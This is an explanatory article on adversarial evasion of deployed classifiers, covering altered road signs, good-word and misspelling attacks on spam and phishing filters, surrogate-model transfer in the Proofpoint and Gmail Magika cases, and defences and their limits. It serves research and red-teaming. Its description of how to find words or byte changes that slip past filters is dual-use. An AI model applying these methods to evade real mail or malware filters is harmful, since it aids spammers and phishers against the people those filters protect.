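# Adversarial inputs to deployed classifiers: altered road signs, disguised spam and the tests that expose them

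## How a false input reaches a deployed classifier

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of several classes. A mail filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and the sign reader in a car sorts parts of a camera image into stop signs, speed limits and other signs. Most classifiers now learn from examples that people have labelled, so nobody writes down the exact rule the program applies. That allows evasion, in which an attacker changes an input at the time of use, but not the model itself, so that the trained classifier gets it wrong.

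Evasion was known before neural networks made it famous. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the early known instances to 1988. In 2004 two groups showed that the simple additive classifiers inside spam filters could be evaded. In 2013 two more groups independently found an effective way to search for inputs that mislead neural networks.

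Ordinary testing tends to miss a classifier's vulnerability to adversarial inputs because developers usually measure accuracy on data that nobody created with their classifier in mind. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) points out that high accuracy on such data does not guarantee reliable behaviour on malicious input.

### From features to a class

SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, is a simple example of a classifier. Each of its rules checks a message for some property, and these properties are the classifier's features. Each rule also carries a number of points, which is negative if the property counts in the message's favour. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program adds up the points of all the rules that match and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a set threshold. The total is the score, and "spam" or "not spam" is the class.

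Suppose a message matches three rules worth 2.4, 1.9 and 1.2 points. Its score is 5.5, so the program marks it as spam at the default threshold of 5.0. The sender only has to lower the score by a little over half a point to get the message delivered, even if it still doesn't look like personal mail.

A spam filter can mark a legitimate message as spam, which is a false positive, or let a spam message through, which is a false negative. Raising the threshold, the score at which a message is marked as spam, gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail SpamAssassin Conf* calls a threshold of 5.0 "quite aggressive" and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider, which would let a message with 5.5 points through. The higher thresholds are suggested because, as jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* explains, most people find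 a lost legitimate message much worse than a spam message in the inbox. Large providers have the same priority. Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* sets a target of more than 99% effectiveness against spam, but allows fewer than one false positive in 250,000. This priority helps attackers, because a filter's operator can't respond to every new trick by lowering the threshold.

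Some spam filters base their scores on data instead of points set by hand. The content filter described in Microsoft's *Antispam protection in Exchange Server* uses data from legitimate and spam messages to give each message a "spam confidence level". An image classifier's raw features are the brightness values of thousands of pixels, which a neural network turns into a score for each possible class. For a sign reader, a false negative is a real sign that the car misses, and a false positive is a sign that it detects when none is there. Researchers call attempts to cause false negatives hiding attacks and attempts to cause false positives appearing attacks.

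### A road sign and an email on their way to the model

The input path is the chain of steps that leads from something in the world to the model, and from the model to whatever action its output triggers.

When a car approaches a stop sign, light from the sign enters a camera behind the windscreen, and the sensor turns it into numbers. A cable carries the numbers to an electronic control unit, where software prepares the image and passes it to an object detector, a neural network that locates and names signs. The car then shows the sign to the driver or, in more automated vehicles, reacts to it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports direct evidence of sign-reading cameras in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. According to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA)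 set to become mandatory across Europe*, every new car sold in the European Union from July 2024 must have a system that helps the driver keep to the speed limit, and carmakers commonly use a camera for this.

An attacker can interfere most easily at the source, by putting stickers on a sign, replacing its whole face with a printed poster, or putting up a false sign where none stood before. Interfering in transit is harder, because the attacker has to reach the link between the sensor and the control unit, either to alter the image data or to swap the camera for another device. To guard against this, the *MIPI Camera Security Framework*, from an industry body that specifies camera interfaces, lets a car authenticate the parts of its camera system and check that nobody has tampered with the data. These checks establish only that the image came unchanged from the genuine camera, so they don't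 protect against stickers on a sign, which the camera records accurately.

An email takes a longer route to the classifier. At Microsoft, an incoming message first goes through connection filtering, which checks the sender's reputation and stops most spam. Microsoft then scans the message for malware and applies any rules the recipient's organisation has set up. Next comes content filtering, where classifiers check the message for spam and phishing. Depending on the result, the message goes to the inbox, the junk folder or quarantine.

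An attacker who sends email has an advantage over one who puts stickers on road signs, because the sender writes the entire input and can easily change it at the source. Anyone who controls a mail server along the way could also intercept and alter other people's messages, though a spammer rarely needs to. Replacement means sending a forged message under someone else's name, which anti-spoofing checks are meant to catch.

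An input may pass through several classifiers, and an attacker may prefer to fool a minor one. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied what happens to a Gmail attachment. A fast scanner first looks for the signatures of known malware. If it finds nothing, other programs identify the file type and send the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents or Windows programs. One of these programs is a neural network called Magika, which doesn't detect malware itself and which its developers never presented as resistant to attack. The researchers misled Magika in 90% of cases by changing a handful of bytes, and a malicious file could then be sent to a scanner built for a different file type.

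An attack that fools Magika succeeds at the model level, because one model gives a wrong output. It succeeds at the system level only if the malicious file is delivered despite the product's other checks. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated both, the second in a proof of concept done with Gmail's permission. A model-level success does not always lead to a system-level one, because a file sent to the wrong scanner may still be caught. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that commercial sign readers in cars commonly store a detected sign until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides the sign for only part of the approach may not matter.

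### An adversarial example as a search

The altered inputs in these cases are adversarial examples. Call the classifier $f$, the original input $x$ and its true class $y$. The attacker is looking for an $x'$ such that

$$x' \in S(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y,$$

although a person who looked at $x'$ would still say $y$. Here $S(x)$ is the permitted set, which contains every altered version of $x$ that the attacker may use.

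This is the untargeted form, where any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the adversary wants one particular wrong class $t$, so the condition becomes $f(x') = t$. The two forms are equivalent for a spam filter with two classes, since a spam message that isn't classed as spam can only be classed as legitimate. The difference is large for road signs, where getting a stop sign classed as any other sign is easier than getting it classed as a speed limit.

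The awkward part of the definition is the person. A search may run through thousands of candidates, and nobody can ask a human about each one. So researchers usually choose a permitted set so small that the true class can't have changed. For images the standard choice, which Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, set out in general form, is a ball around the original:

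$$S(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

No single pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes how, with a small enough $\varepsilon$, the two pictures can look identical to the eye while the network names the animal correctly in only one of them. This limit is a convenience, however. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the whole set-up a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, and warns against treating it as a model of real-world security.

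No person is needed to judge whether a file is malware, because that depends on what the file does when it runs. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that a file with a thousand changed bytes is as valid an attack as one with ten, provided it still does its damage.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a broader definition, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it was altered from an existing one. A spam message written from scratch would qualify. This definition is closer to how attackers behave, but the narrower one lets a tester compare every altered input with its original and say what the alteration achieved.

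### Why small changes add up

Why should there be an $x'$ so close to $x$ in the first place? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only addition and multiplication. Take a classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b.$$

An attacker who wants to lower the score moves every feature by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so if there are $n$ features and their average absolute weight is $m$, the score falls by $\varepsilon m n$ in total.

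With 1,000 features, an average absolute weight of 0.5 and a change of 0.01 in each feature, the score moves by $1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 5$, although each feature contributes only about 0.005. An input that was 3 points on one side of the threshold ends up 2 points on the other. With ten features, the same change to each would move the score by only 0.05 and probably not change the classification. For a fixed change per feature, the effect grows with the number of features, and images have a great many features.

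The attack works because the changes all push in the same direction. If the 1,000 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel. The expected shift would be zero, and if every weight were exactly 0.5 in size, the typical shift would be about 0.16, or about one-thirtieth of 5. So a classifier can cope well with dirt, grain and camera noise and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

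Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial inputs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong after a worst-case change to the images, which people could still read easily. They also trained a neural network on images with random noise, but this gave it little protection. Its error rate on adversarial examples was between 86% and 90%, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for an unprotected network. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

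For a linear classifier the explanation is exact. Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common designs behave almost linearly over short distances. An attacker can therefore use the model's gradient to find the harmful direction at each point and follow it (gradient-based search). Researchers still dispute how much of the problem this explains. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) lists near-linearity as one of three families of explanation and reports no consensus. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possibility, that image models rely on features that don't match human perception. The sum above shows that small changes *can* be enough, but it doesn't prove that they are why any particular network fails.

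### What the attacker is free to change

The calculation assumed that the attacker can change every feature by 0.01. This is realistic for an image file, because pixel values are numbers on a fine scale and someone who has the file can edit all of them. Little of this applies to a printed sign or an email.

Someone who tampers with a road sign can change only its surface, not the sky behind it, the camera or the weather. The change also has to show up in camera images taken at different distances and angles and in different light, and a 1% shift in brightness would be lost. But it doesn't have to be invisible, because drivers often see signs with stickers and graffiti and still know what they mean. Compared with an attacker who edits an image's pixels directly, someone altering a sign has fewer places to make changes but can make much larger changes.

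Text consists of whole characters and words, so a spammer can't change it by arbitrarily small amounts, and a SpamAssassin rule either matches or doesn't. The spammer therefore makes fewer, larger changes, such as adding words that are common in legitimate mail (a good word attack). The recipient must still be able to read the offer and act on it, which limits what the spammer can change. The altered message doesn't have to pass for the original, because the recipient never sees the original.

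Gilmer and colleagues sorted such situations into five sets of rules. In the strictest, the attacker receives an input at random and may make only changes that a person couldn't detect. The second allows noticeable changes as long as the content survives. In the third, the attacker can submit anything that looks like a real input, and in the fourth, anything that carries a required payload, such as working malware. The fifth has no restrictions. Their example of the second is an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match. The pirate has to get past a program that compares the stream with the original, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with odd cropping, so a limit on pixel changes would make no sense for this attacker.

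They complained that, in many papers on defences, researchers used the first set of rules without asking who would have to obey them in practice. The complaint is fair, because a classifier that resists tiny pixel changes may still misclassify an image with a large sticker on it, and the reverse could also be true.

### Stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge

The permitted set is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In NIST's March 2025 classification (AI 100-2 E2025), Vassilev and colleagues give testers a common vocabulary for writing threat models. They separate generative AI, such as chatbots, from predictive AI, which includes classifiers, and sort attacks on predictive systems along four dimensions.

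The stage is either training, when the model learns, or deployment, when it is in use. The goal can be to make the system unavailable to others (an availability breakdown), to make it produce wrong results that suit the attacker (an integrity violation) or to extract private information about the model or its training data (a privacy compromise). Capabilities come in six kinds:

| Capability | What it means | Where it matters |
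|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker can insert or modify training examples | Data poisoning |
| Model control | The attacker can change the model's parameters | Model poisoning |
| Testing data control | The attacker can alter inputs to the deployed model | Evasion |
| Label limit | The attacker can't choose the labels of training examples | Clean-label poisoning |
| Source code control | The attacker can modify the learning program or its libraries | Backdoors |
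| Query access | The attacker can submit inputs and read the answers | Black-box evasion, many privacy attacks |

"Testing data" means whatever the deployed model receives, not the data its developer uses to test it. "Label limit" is a restriction on the attacker, although NIST counts it among the capabilities.

The table also shows the difference between evasion and poisoning. A poisoner makes a classifier worse by corrupting its training data or the model itself. For example, a spammer might get misleading messages into a spam filter's training data, an attack that researchers demonstrated as early as 2008. A spammer who instead rewords a message to get past a finished filter is evading it. Careful control of the training data protects against poisoning but not evasion. In a backdoor attack, which combines the two, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to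 an input to trigger the error.

The last of the four lines is the adversary's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows almost nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Anything in between is gray-box. White-box access seems unlikely for a deployed product, and Vassilev and colleagues call it a very strong assumption. Testers still assume it to learn how the system performs against the worst possible adversary.

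How much a black-box attacker can do depends on what the system returns. If it returns its confidence ("92% spam"), the attacker can see after each attempt whether the last change helped. The search is harder when the system returns only the class, because the attacker gets less information. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

### Surrogate models and transfer

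An attacker who can't inspect a model, or can't query it without drawing attention, can instead find or train a similar model, called a surrogate model, and attack that. If an adversarial example made for the surrogate also fools the target, it has transferred.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that many different models, trained on different portions of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. An example built against a surrogate model can therefore transfer to a target with a different design and training data. One explanation is that models learning the same task draw similar boundaries between the classes. Transfer is far from certain, and depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

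Wang and colleagues regard transfer from a surrogate model as the most realistic threat model for car makers' sign readers, because the software is closed and nobody has found a general way to reverse-engineer it. Attackers did not need a surrogate for Gmail's file router, because Google had published Magika as open source and Nasr and colleagues found that the production system used exactly the same parameters. Google has since deployed a hardened version that relies partly on keeping some details secret.

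Real attackers often use simpler methods than these. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of a mathematical search. The study covers only one detector and one batch of samples, but it is a good reason to include simple image edits in tests alongside more sophisticated attacks.

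### Attack success rate, red teams and test suites

Testers compare attacks by their attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the classifier gets wrong once they are altered. Say a filter catches 950 of 1,000 spam messages. A tester alters those 950, and the filter now misses 190 of them, so the attack success rate is 190 out of 950, or 20%. The 50 messages that the filter missed from the start don't count, because the attack didn't cause those errors. Including them would overstate the rate as 240 out of 1,000, or 24%.

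An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without its threat model. In the Gmail study, the undefended router failed in 90% of cases. An attacker with ample resources succeeded against the defended router in only 20% of cases, and had to change almost four times as many bytes. The two percentages alone understate the improvement.

A red team is a group of people who run such tests before an attacker does. NIST describes red teaming in its glossary as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. The red team may belong to the company that built the classifier or come from outside.

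The basic unit of testing is the test case, which pairs an altered input with the answer the classifier should give, such as a photograph of a stickered stop sign with the expected answer "stop". A test suite is an organised collection of test cases that the team can run again whenever the model or its defences change. A useful suite keeps each altered input with its unaltered original, because without the original nobody can tell whether the alteration caused the error.

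## Spam filters tested with added and changed words

In the early 2000s, programmers began to build spam filters that learned from sorted mail which words suggest spam. In *A Plan for Spam*, one of these programmers, Paul Graham (2002), argued that such filters could stop spammers, who had found ways around every other barrier but still had to deliver a message that software could recognise. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam, although spammers had started to design messages to get past such filters. He saw only two ways to do that: "add more good tokens, or use fewer bad ones." A token is a word or any other piece of text that the filter counts.

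Researchers have since tried both on many filters. They have been much less thorough about checking whether the altered message still works as spam.

### How a filter adds up words

The most popular learning filter was naive Bayes. From a collection of sorted mail, it estimates how often each word turns up in spam and how often in legitimate mail. It then treats the words of a new message as independent pieces of evidence, which is the "naive" part, since words in real sentences depend on each other. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a paper from 2005, write the resulting score as a sum:

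$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(X_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

The first term reflects how much of all mail is spam. Each later term is the weight of one feature $X_i$, such as a word. With natural logarithms, a word 2.7 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail has a weight of 1.0, and one 4.5 times as common has a weight of 1.5. A word 2.7 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam has a weight of −1.0.

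Suppose half of all mail is spam, so that the first term is zero, and the filter blocks every message that scores above 1.0. A message with two suspicious words, worth 1.0 and 1.5, scores 2.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer keeps both words and adds two innocent ones worth −1.0 each, the score drops to 0.5 and the filter delivers the message.

A maximum entropy (logistic regression) filter also adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold, but it learns the weights differently. Naive Bayes works out each word's weight separately, so two words that always appear together count twice. A maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together until the totals separate spam from legitimate mail in the training data as well as possible. This usually makes it more accurate, but it can also give a few words very large weights.

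### Ten thousand copies of one message

In 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source spam filter POPFile, showed how a spammer might find innocent words that help a message get past a filter. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with a fixed number of random words added. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which gradually learned which added words helped. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC report on the experiment.

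The method only works if the sender finds out which copies arrived. Graham-Cumming could look in his own inbox, but a spammer would need some signal back from the recipient. The words were also specific to one mailbox, because people train POPFile on their own mail. A word that one person's filter counts as evidence of legitimate mail may have no effect on another's.

On a mailing list for Python programmers, Skip Montanaro objected that the 10,000 messages were unnecessary, because a spammer could take words from web pages and posts connected with the recipient's address. Graham-Cumming replied in *spam classification breaker* (2004) that he had tested this too and found it less effective but practical. Around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his address were "pure ham" (ham is slang for legitimate mail). He attributed the filter's weakness to the naive sum, which counts an innocent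 word wherever it appears.

All 10,000 copies contained the same advertisement, so a recipient could still have read it. The experiment didn't test whether people would respond to an offer surrounded by random words.

### How many words does it take?

Lowd and Meek ran a much larger test. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They tested both on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. The filters used almost 290,000 features, mostly words from the subject line and body.

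To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through.

In a passive attack, the spammer guesses which words the filter associates with legitimate email, while in an active attack, the spammer sends test messages to see which ones the filter blocks. The table shows how many added words each attack needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

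| How the attacker chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes things worse | Makes things worse | None |
| Common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 | None |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam (best source) | 112 | 149 | None |
| The first good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
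| The best words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because by 2004 spammers had used them so much that the average dictionary word had become a sign of spam. Adding common words helped spam get through, but it took around a thousand or more, since most are almost as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Choosing words that were more frequent in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam worked far better. This comparison is close to the calculation that a naive Bayes filter performs, so the attacker is building a rough copy of the filter from public data.

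The active attacks require only the filter's verdict. The attacker first finds a message so close to the threshold that one word can change the verdict, then tests other words in it. Any word that gets the message into the inbox is a good word. The attacker can run more tests to find which good words carry the most weight.

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. But its strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes, so adding that one word could move the median spam message almost two-thirds of the way to the threshold for legitimate mail. An attacker who could find such words needed to add only nine. Lowd and Meek then trained a version of the filter with smaller weights, which took 60% to 100% more words to fool but was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

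Lowd and Meek point out that whether 60,000 test messages is a lot depends on how many mailboxes the spammer could reach. Sending 100,000 would be reasonable for a spammer who wants to reach 10 million mailboxes, but even 10,000 might be too many to get past a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

The exact figures call for some caution. The passive results are estimates from average word weights, and some of them require more words than the attacker's list contained. The filters also blocked 10% of the legitimate messages, far more than any mail provider would accept, although part of that came from users' labelling mistakes. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a stricter limit of 5%, the filters became more vulnerable, as expected when the threshold goes up.

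Nobody read the altered messages, but that matters less than usual for this kind of attack because the spammer only adds words and leaves the original offer intact. Nine extra words would hardly bother a reader, though a thousand might well make the offer hard to find. Lowd and Meek note that an attacker could hide the added words in plausible paragraphs, so they doubted that filters could catch the attack by looking for strings of unrelated words.

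In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek studied how few changes an attacker needs to get a message past a filter. They proved that if the filter adds up weights based only on which words are present, an attacker can always find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages this takes grows only moderately with the number of features. The attacker starts from a message that already gets through, undoes every unnecessary change, and replaces two changes with one wherever that works. The proof counts every changed word equally, though to a reader, losing the product's name does more harm than losing an adjective.

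### Retraining, and filtering as a game

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They disguised the spam in half of their test messages with good words, added these messages to the training data with extra weight, and tested the new filters on the other half. Before retraining, adding up to 100 words from a list of 1,000 had cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% or 87%, depending on the list, and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by more than 99%. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much disguised spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before the attack.

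This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one round and didn't include a spammer who probes the retrained filter and draws up a new list. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Training on mail that attackers have written also gives them a chance to poison the training data.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues proposed a way to prepare a filter for the spammer's next move instead of waiting for it. They objected that standard learning methods assume the data do not depend on the classifier, whereas spammers change their messages because of it. So they described filtering as a game between two players. The adversary looks for the easiest changes that get a message past the filter. The filter's designer works out what those changes would be and builds the filter that performs best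 against them.

In the toy sum, a message with two suspicious words and two very innocent ones scores 0.5, so an ordinary filter delivers it. But a spammer could produce the same message by adding the two innocent words to one that scores 2.5. A filter that allows for this can treat the message as probable spam. Some honest messages contain the same mixture of words, so the filter has to weigh how often each case occurs.

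In spam experiments, Dalvi and colleagues found that their approach could greatly outperform a classifier trained in the standard way. But each change to the filter changes the spammer's best move, which in turn changes the filter's best reply, with no obvious stopping point. A full solution to this game would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with nearly the same title, explains that computing one becomes too complex in games this general.

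Dalvi and colleagues therefore needed strong assumptions. As Lowd and Meek describe them, the attacker knows the filter completely and plays perfectly, yet doesn't know that the filter has been adjusted in response. Lowd and Meek call this unrealistic. Real spammers start out knowing less about the filter, but they keep trying and would soon notice that their old tricks had stopped working. The game also represents the human reader only indirectly, through the penalty it assigns to each change. If the penalty is wrong, the filter will be tuned to catch messages that no spammer would send.

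### Judging the parts of a message separately

Adding good words to spam works because the filter scores the whole message as a single sum. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tried to prevent this by splitting each message into parts. Their filter classes a message as spam if any part looks like spam. The method, multiple-instance learning, came from drug research, where a molecule can take several shapes and counts as active if any of them binds to the target.

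In the toy example, suppose the split puts the two suspicious words in one part and the two innocent words in the other. The parts score 2.5 and −2.0. The innocent words no longer offset the suspicious ones, so the filter blocks the message.

The result then depends on how well the message is split, and Jorgensen and colleagues tried four methods. The simplest cuts the message in half, which makes sense because spammers usually put the good words at the beginning or end to keep the offer legible. A spammer could defeat it by mixing the good words in with the rest, though this might make the offer harder to read. The second method sorts the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate groups, regardless of their position in the message. The other two also ignore word order, and compare the message with an average spam message and an average legitimate one.

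When messages were suitably split into parts, the multiple-instance filter resisted good word attacks better than ordinary logistic regression and other common filters. Jorgensen and colleagues also confirmed that retraining on disguised messages can help. But because one bad part is enough to mark a message as spam, a legitimate message has more chances to be misclassified. A friendly email that quotes an advertisement, for instance, might have one part that looks like spam.

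Jorgensen and colleagues also describe a 2005 test by Webb and colleagues, which used about a million messages and four filters. Each filter was up to 98% accurate on normal mail. When the researchers combined spam with portions of real legitimate messages, accuracy fell to between 50% and 75%. Some of these mixtures contained twice as much legitimate text as spam, so a reader would have to find the spam among the legitimate text.

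### A commercial filter that revealed its scores

In Lowd and Meek's active attacks, the attacker saw only whether the filter blocked a message. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records a 2019 case in which outsiders could also see the scores. Two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, noticed that an email protection product from Proofpoint wrote its scores into message headers. They collected these scores and trained a surrogate model to reproduce them. They could then use the surrogate to learn which features of a message led to better or worse scores, and apply this knowledge to the real product. The weakness is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634.

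Keeping a model's design secret offers limited protection. Proofpoint hadn't published its model, but a large set of messages with their scores was enough to imitate it. Keeping scores out of outgoing headers closes this route, although an attacker can still learn something from whether a message arrives. The public record doesn't establish whether an email written to score well would also have deceived its recipient.

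### Six neural filters

Naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters ignore word order. Neural networks can take order and context into account, which might make them harder to fool. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) tested six neural networks in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*.

Two of the six models were LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and keep a memory of earlier words. One of these had an added attention layer that gives more weight to important words. The others were a plain "dense" network, a convolutional network that looks for short word patterns, a transformer, which relates all the words of a text to each other, and DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on a large amount of general text. Hotoğlu and colleagues trained the models on 80% of each of three public email collections and tested them on the rest. The collections were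 SpamAssassin (about 9,400 messages), Enron (about 33,700) and TREC 2007 (about 75,400).

The researchers chose which words to change by giving the LSTM filter single words and recording how strongly it classified each one as spam. They then changed the chosen words in the test messages for all six filters. The LSTM therefore served as a surrogate for the other five filters, and the attack had to transfer to them.

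The table gives each filter's accuracy on the Enron collection, in percent. The last column comes from a separate set of 1,000 emails written by GPT-3.5, half of them spam.

| Filter | Unaltered | Words replaced by an unknown token | Words deleted | Synonyms | Letters inserted | AI-written emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 96.3 | 64.4 | 45.6 |
| Dense | 98.4 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 32.2 |
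| Convolutional | 98.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 97.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 76.3 | 80.5 | 97.4 | 79.9 | 39.8 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 85.4 | 39.6 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 55.4 | 81.3 | 93.8 | 63.7 | 71.0 |

These accuracies cover spam and legitimate mail together, so they understate the damage. About half of the test set is spam, so a filter that put every message in the same class would still score about 50%. An accuracy of 55.4% is therefore close to complete failure.

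The choice of words mattered more than the number. When Hotoğlu and colleagues selected words by two other methods, deleting them left the LSTM filter about 96% accurate, instead of 65.4%. Words chosen with the LSTM's own scores affected the LSTM most, as expected, but DistilBERT did just as badly when unknown tokens replaced the words. Hotoğlu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on general text may perform poorly on specialized language. Results on the SpamAssassin collection were similar, except that the transformer and DistilBERT did better. The attacks were less successful on TREC 2007, but there they changed only 0.3% of the words, compared with 3% in the other two collections.

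The changes that did the most damage to the filters are also the most likely to stop a message from working as spam. If an attacker deletes the words that most clearly mark a message as spam, this may also remove the offer, and then the filter isn't wrong to let the message through. An unknown token is a placeholder inside the filter, so a real email would need some meaningless string in its place. Inserting letters can turn "localhost" into "loscahblhost", which a patient reader might work out.

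Synonyms preserve the meaning best, and they barely affected the filters. However, many of the chosen words had no synonym, so this attack changed less text than the others, and the result doesn't show that the filters are safe against any change a reader would accept. More generally, Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to verify whether an altered email is still spam. Without that check, nobody can say how many of the errors were successful evasions.

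At the sentence level, the first attack added legitimate sentences to spam, a more natural form of the good word attack. Five of the six filters kept an accuracy between 91% and 98%. The published table gives only 59% for the convolutional network, but that figure probably belongs to a different test, since according to the text all six filters resisted the attack well. Adding spam sentences to legitimate mail did far more harm, reducing the transformer's accuracy to 56%. Anyone seems unlikely to carry out this second attack, since a spammer gains little by getting other people's email blocked. The correct label is also unclear, because a legitimate email containing a sentence of advertising may deserve to be called spam.

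The most dramatic figures came from the AI-written emails, on which five of the six filters did worse than a coin toss. But these emails were written from scratch, so there are no originals to compare them with. The filters had been trained on mail that was about twenty years old, and they might also have done badly on modern email written by people. Hotoğlu and colleagues also use "false positive" and "false negative" inconsistently, so their counts don't show whether the filters mostly let AI-written spam through or mostly blocked legitimate AI-written mail, which are very different failures for a mail provider.

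### Correcting the spelling first

Spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters. Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, a report on an earlier talk by Graham-Cumming, observed that most recipients understand "V1agra", but a basic filter that looks for particular words might miss it. An obvious response is to correct the spelling before filtering the text.

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, tested classifiers that detect phishing, fraudulent email that tries to obtain passwords or money. They trained five kinds of classifier on 96,000 legitimate and 24,000 phishing emails. One version of each classifier received text after ordinary cleaning, such as removing punctuation and very common words. For the other version, a program also corrected the spelling and split words that had been run together.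 They then altered about 500 phishing emails with four attack programs that insert, delete, swap or replace letters.

One of these programs, DeepWordBug, changes the words that matter most to the classifier. About 97% of its attacks on logistic regression succeeded, with or without the extra step in training. When Kulal and colleagues put the successful attacks through cleaning again, the classifier recognised 16% of them as phishing with ordinary cleaning and 94% with spelling correction and word splitting. For a small neural network, the figures were 18% and 89%.

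Other results were weaker. A method that compares each email with its nearest neighbours in the training data reached only 47% against DeepWordBug, and a support vector machine scored 78% with the extra step but 85% without it. Against another program, TextBugger, the five classifiers with spelling correction recognised between 39% and 78% of the altered emails. One classifier has exactly the same results under two different attacks, which suggests a copying error.

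A more basic limitation is that the attack programs searched only for changes that fooled the classifier, and the researchers ran the spelling corrector over the altered text afterwards. Most of the changes were ordinary misspellings, which a spelling corrector is designed to fix. An adaptive attack would have included the corrector in the search and kept only changes it didn't undo. The 94% is therefore best read as the protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the corrector.

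On unaltered emails from a later period than the training data, the extra step raised the share of phishing that the small neural network caught from 90% to 93%. But it also raised the share of legitimate emails wrongly marked as phishing from about 3.6% to 5.5%, calculated from the precision and recall that Kulal and colleagues report. Both error rates are far above the limit that Microsoft sets for its mail service. The step may turn some unusual but harmless words into suspicious ones, which could explain part of the increase, though the study doesn't examine this.

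Kulal and colleagues limited how far a message could change, for example by capping the number of altered letters. For the TextBugger attack, they also required another language model to score the new text as similar to the old. These limits substitute for a human reader's judgment, but they were loose enough that TextBugger changed more than half of the words when attacking logistic regression. The printed examples are strings of keywords without the small connecting words of a normal sentence, so they give little idea of how a complete email would have looked to its recipient.

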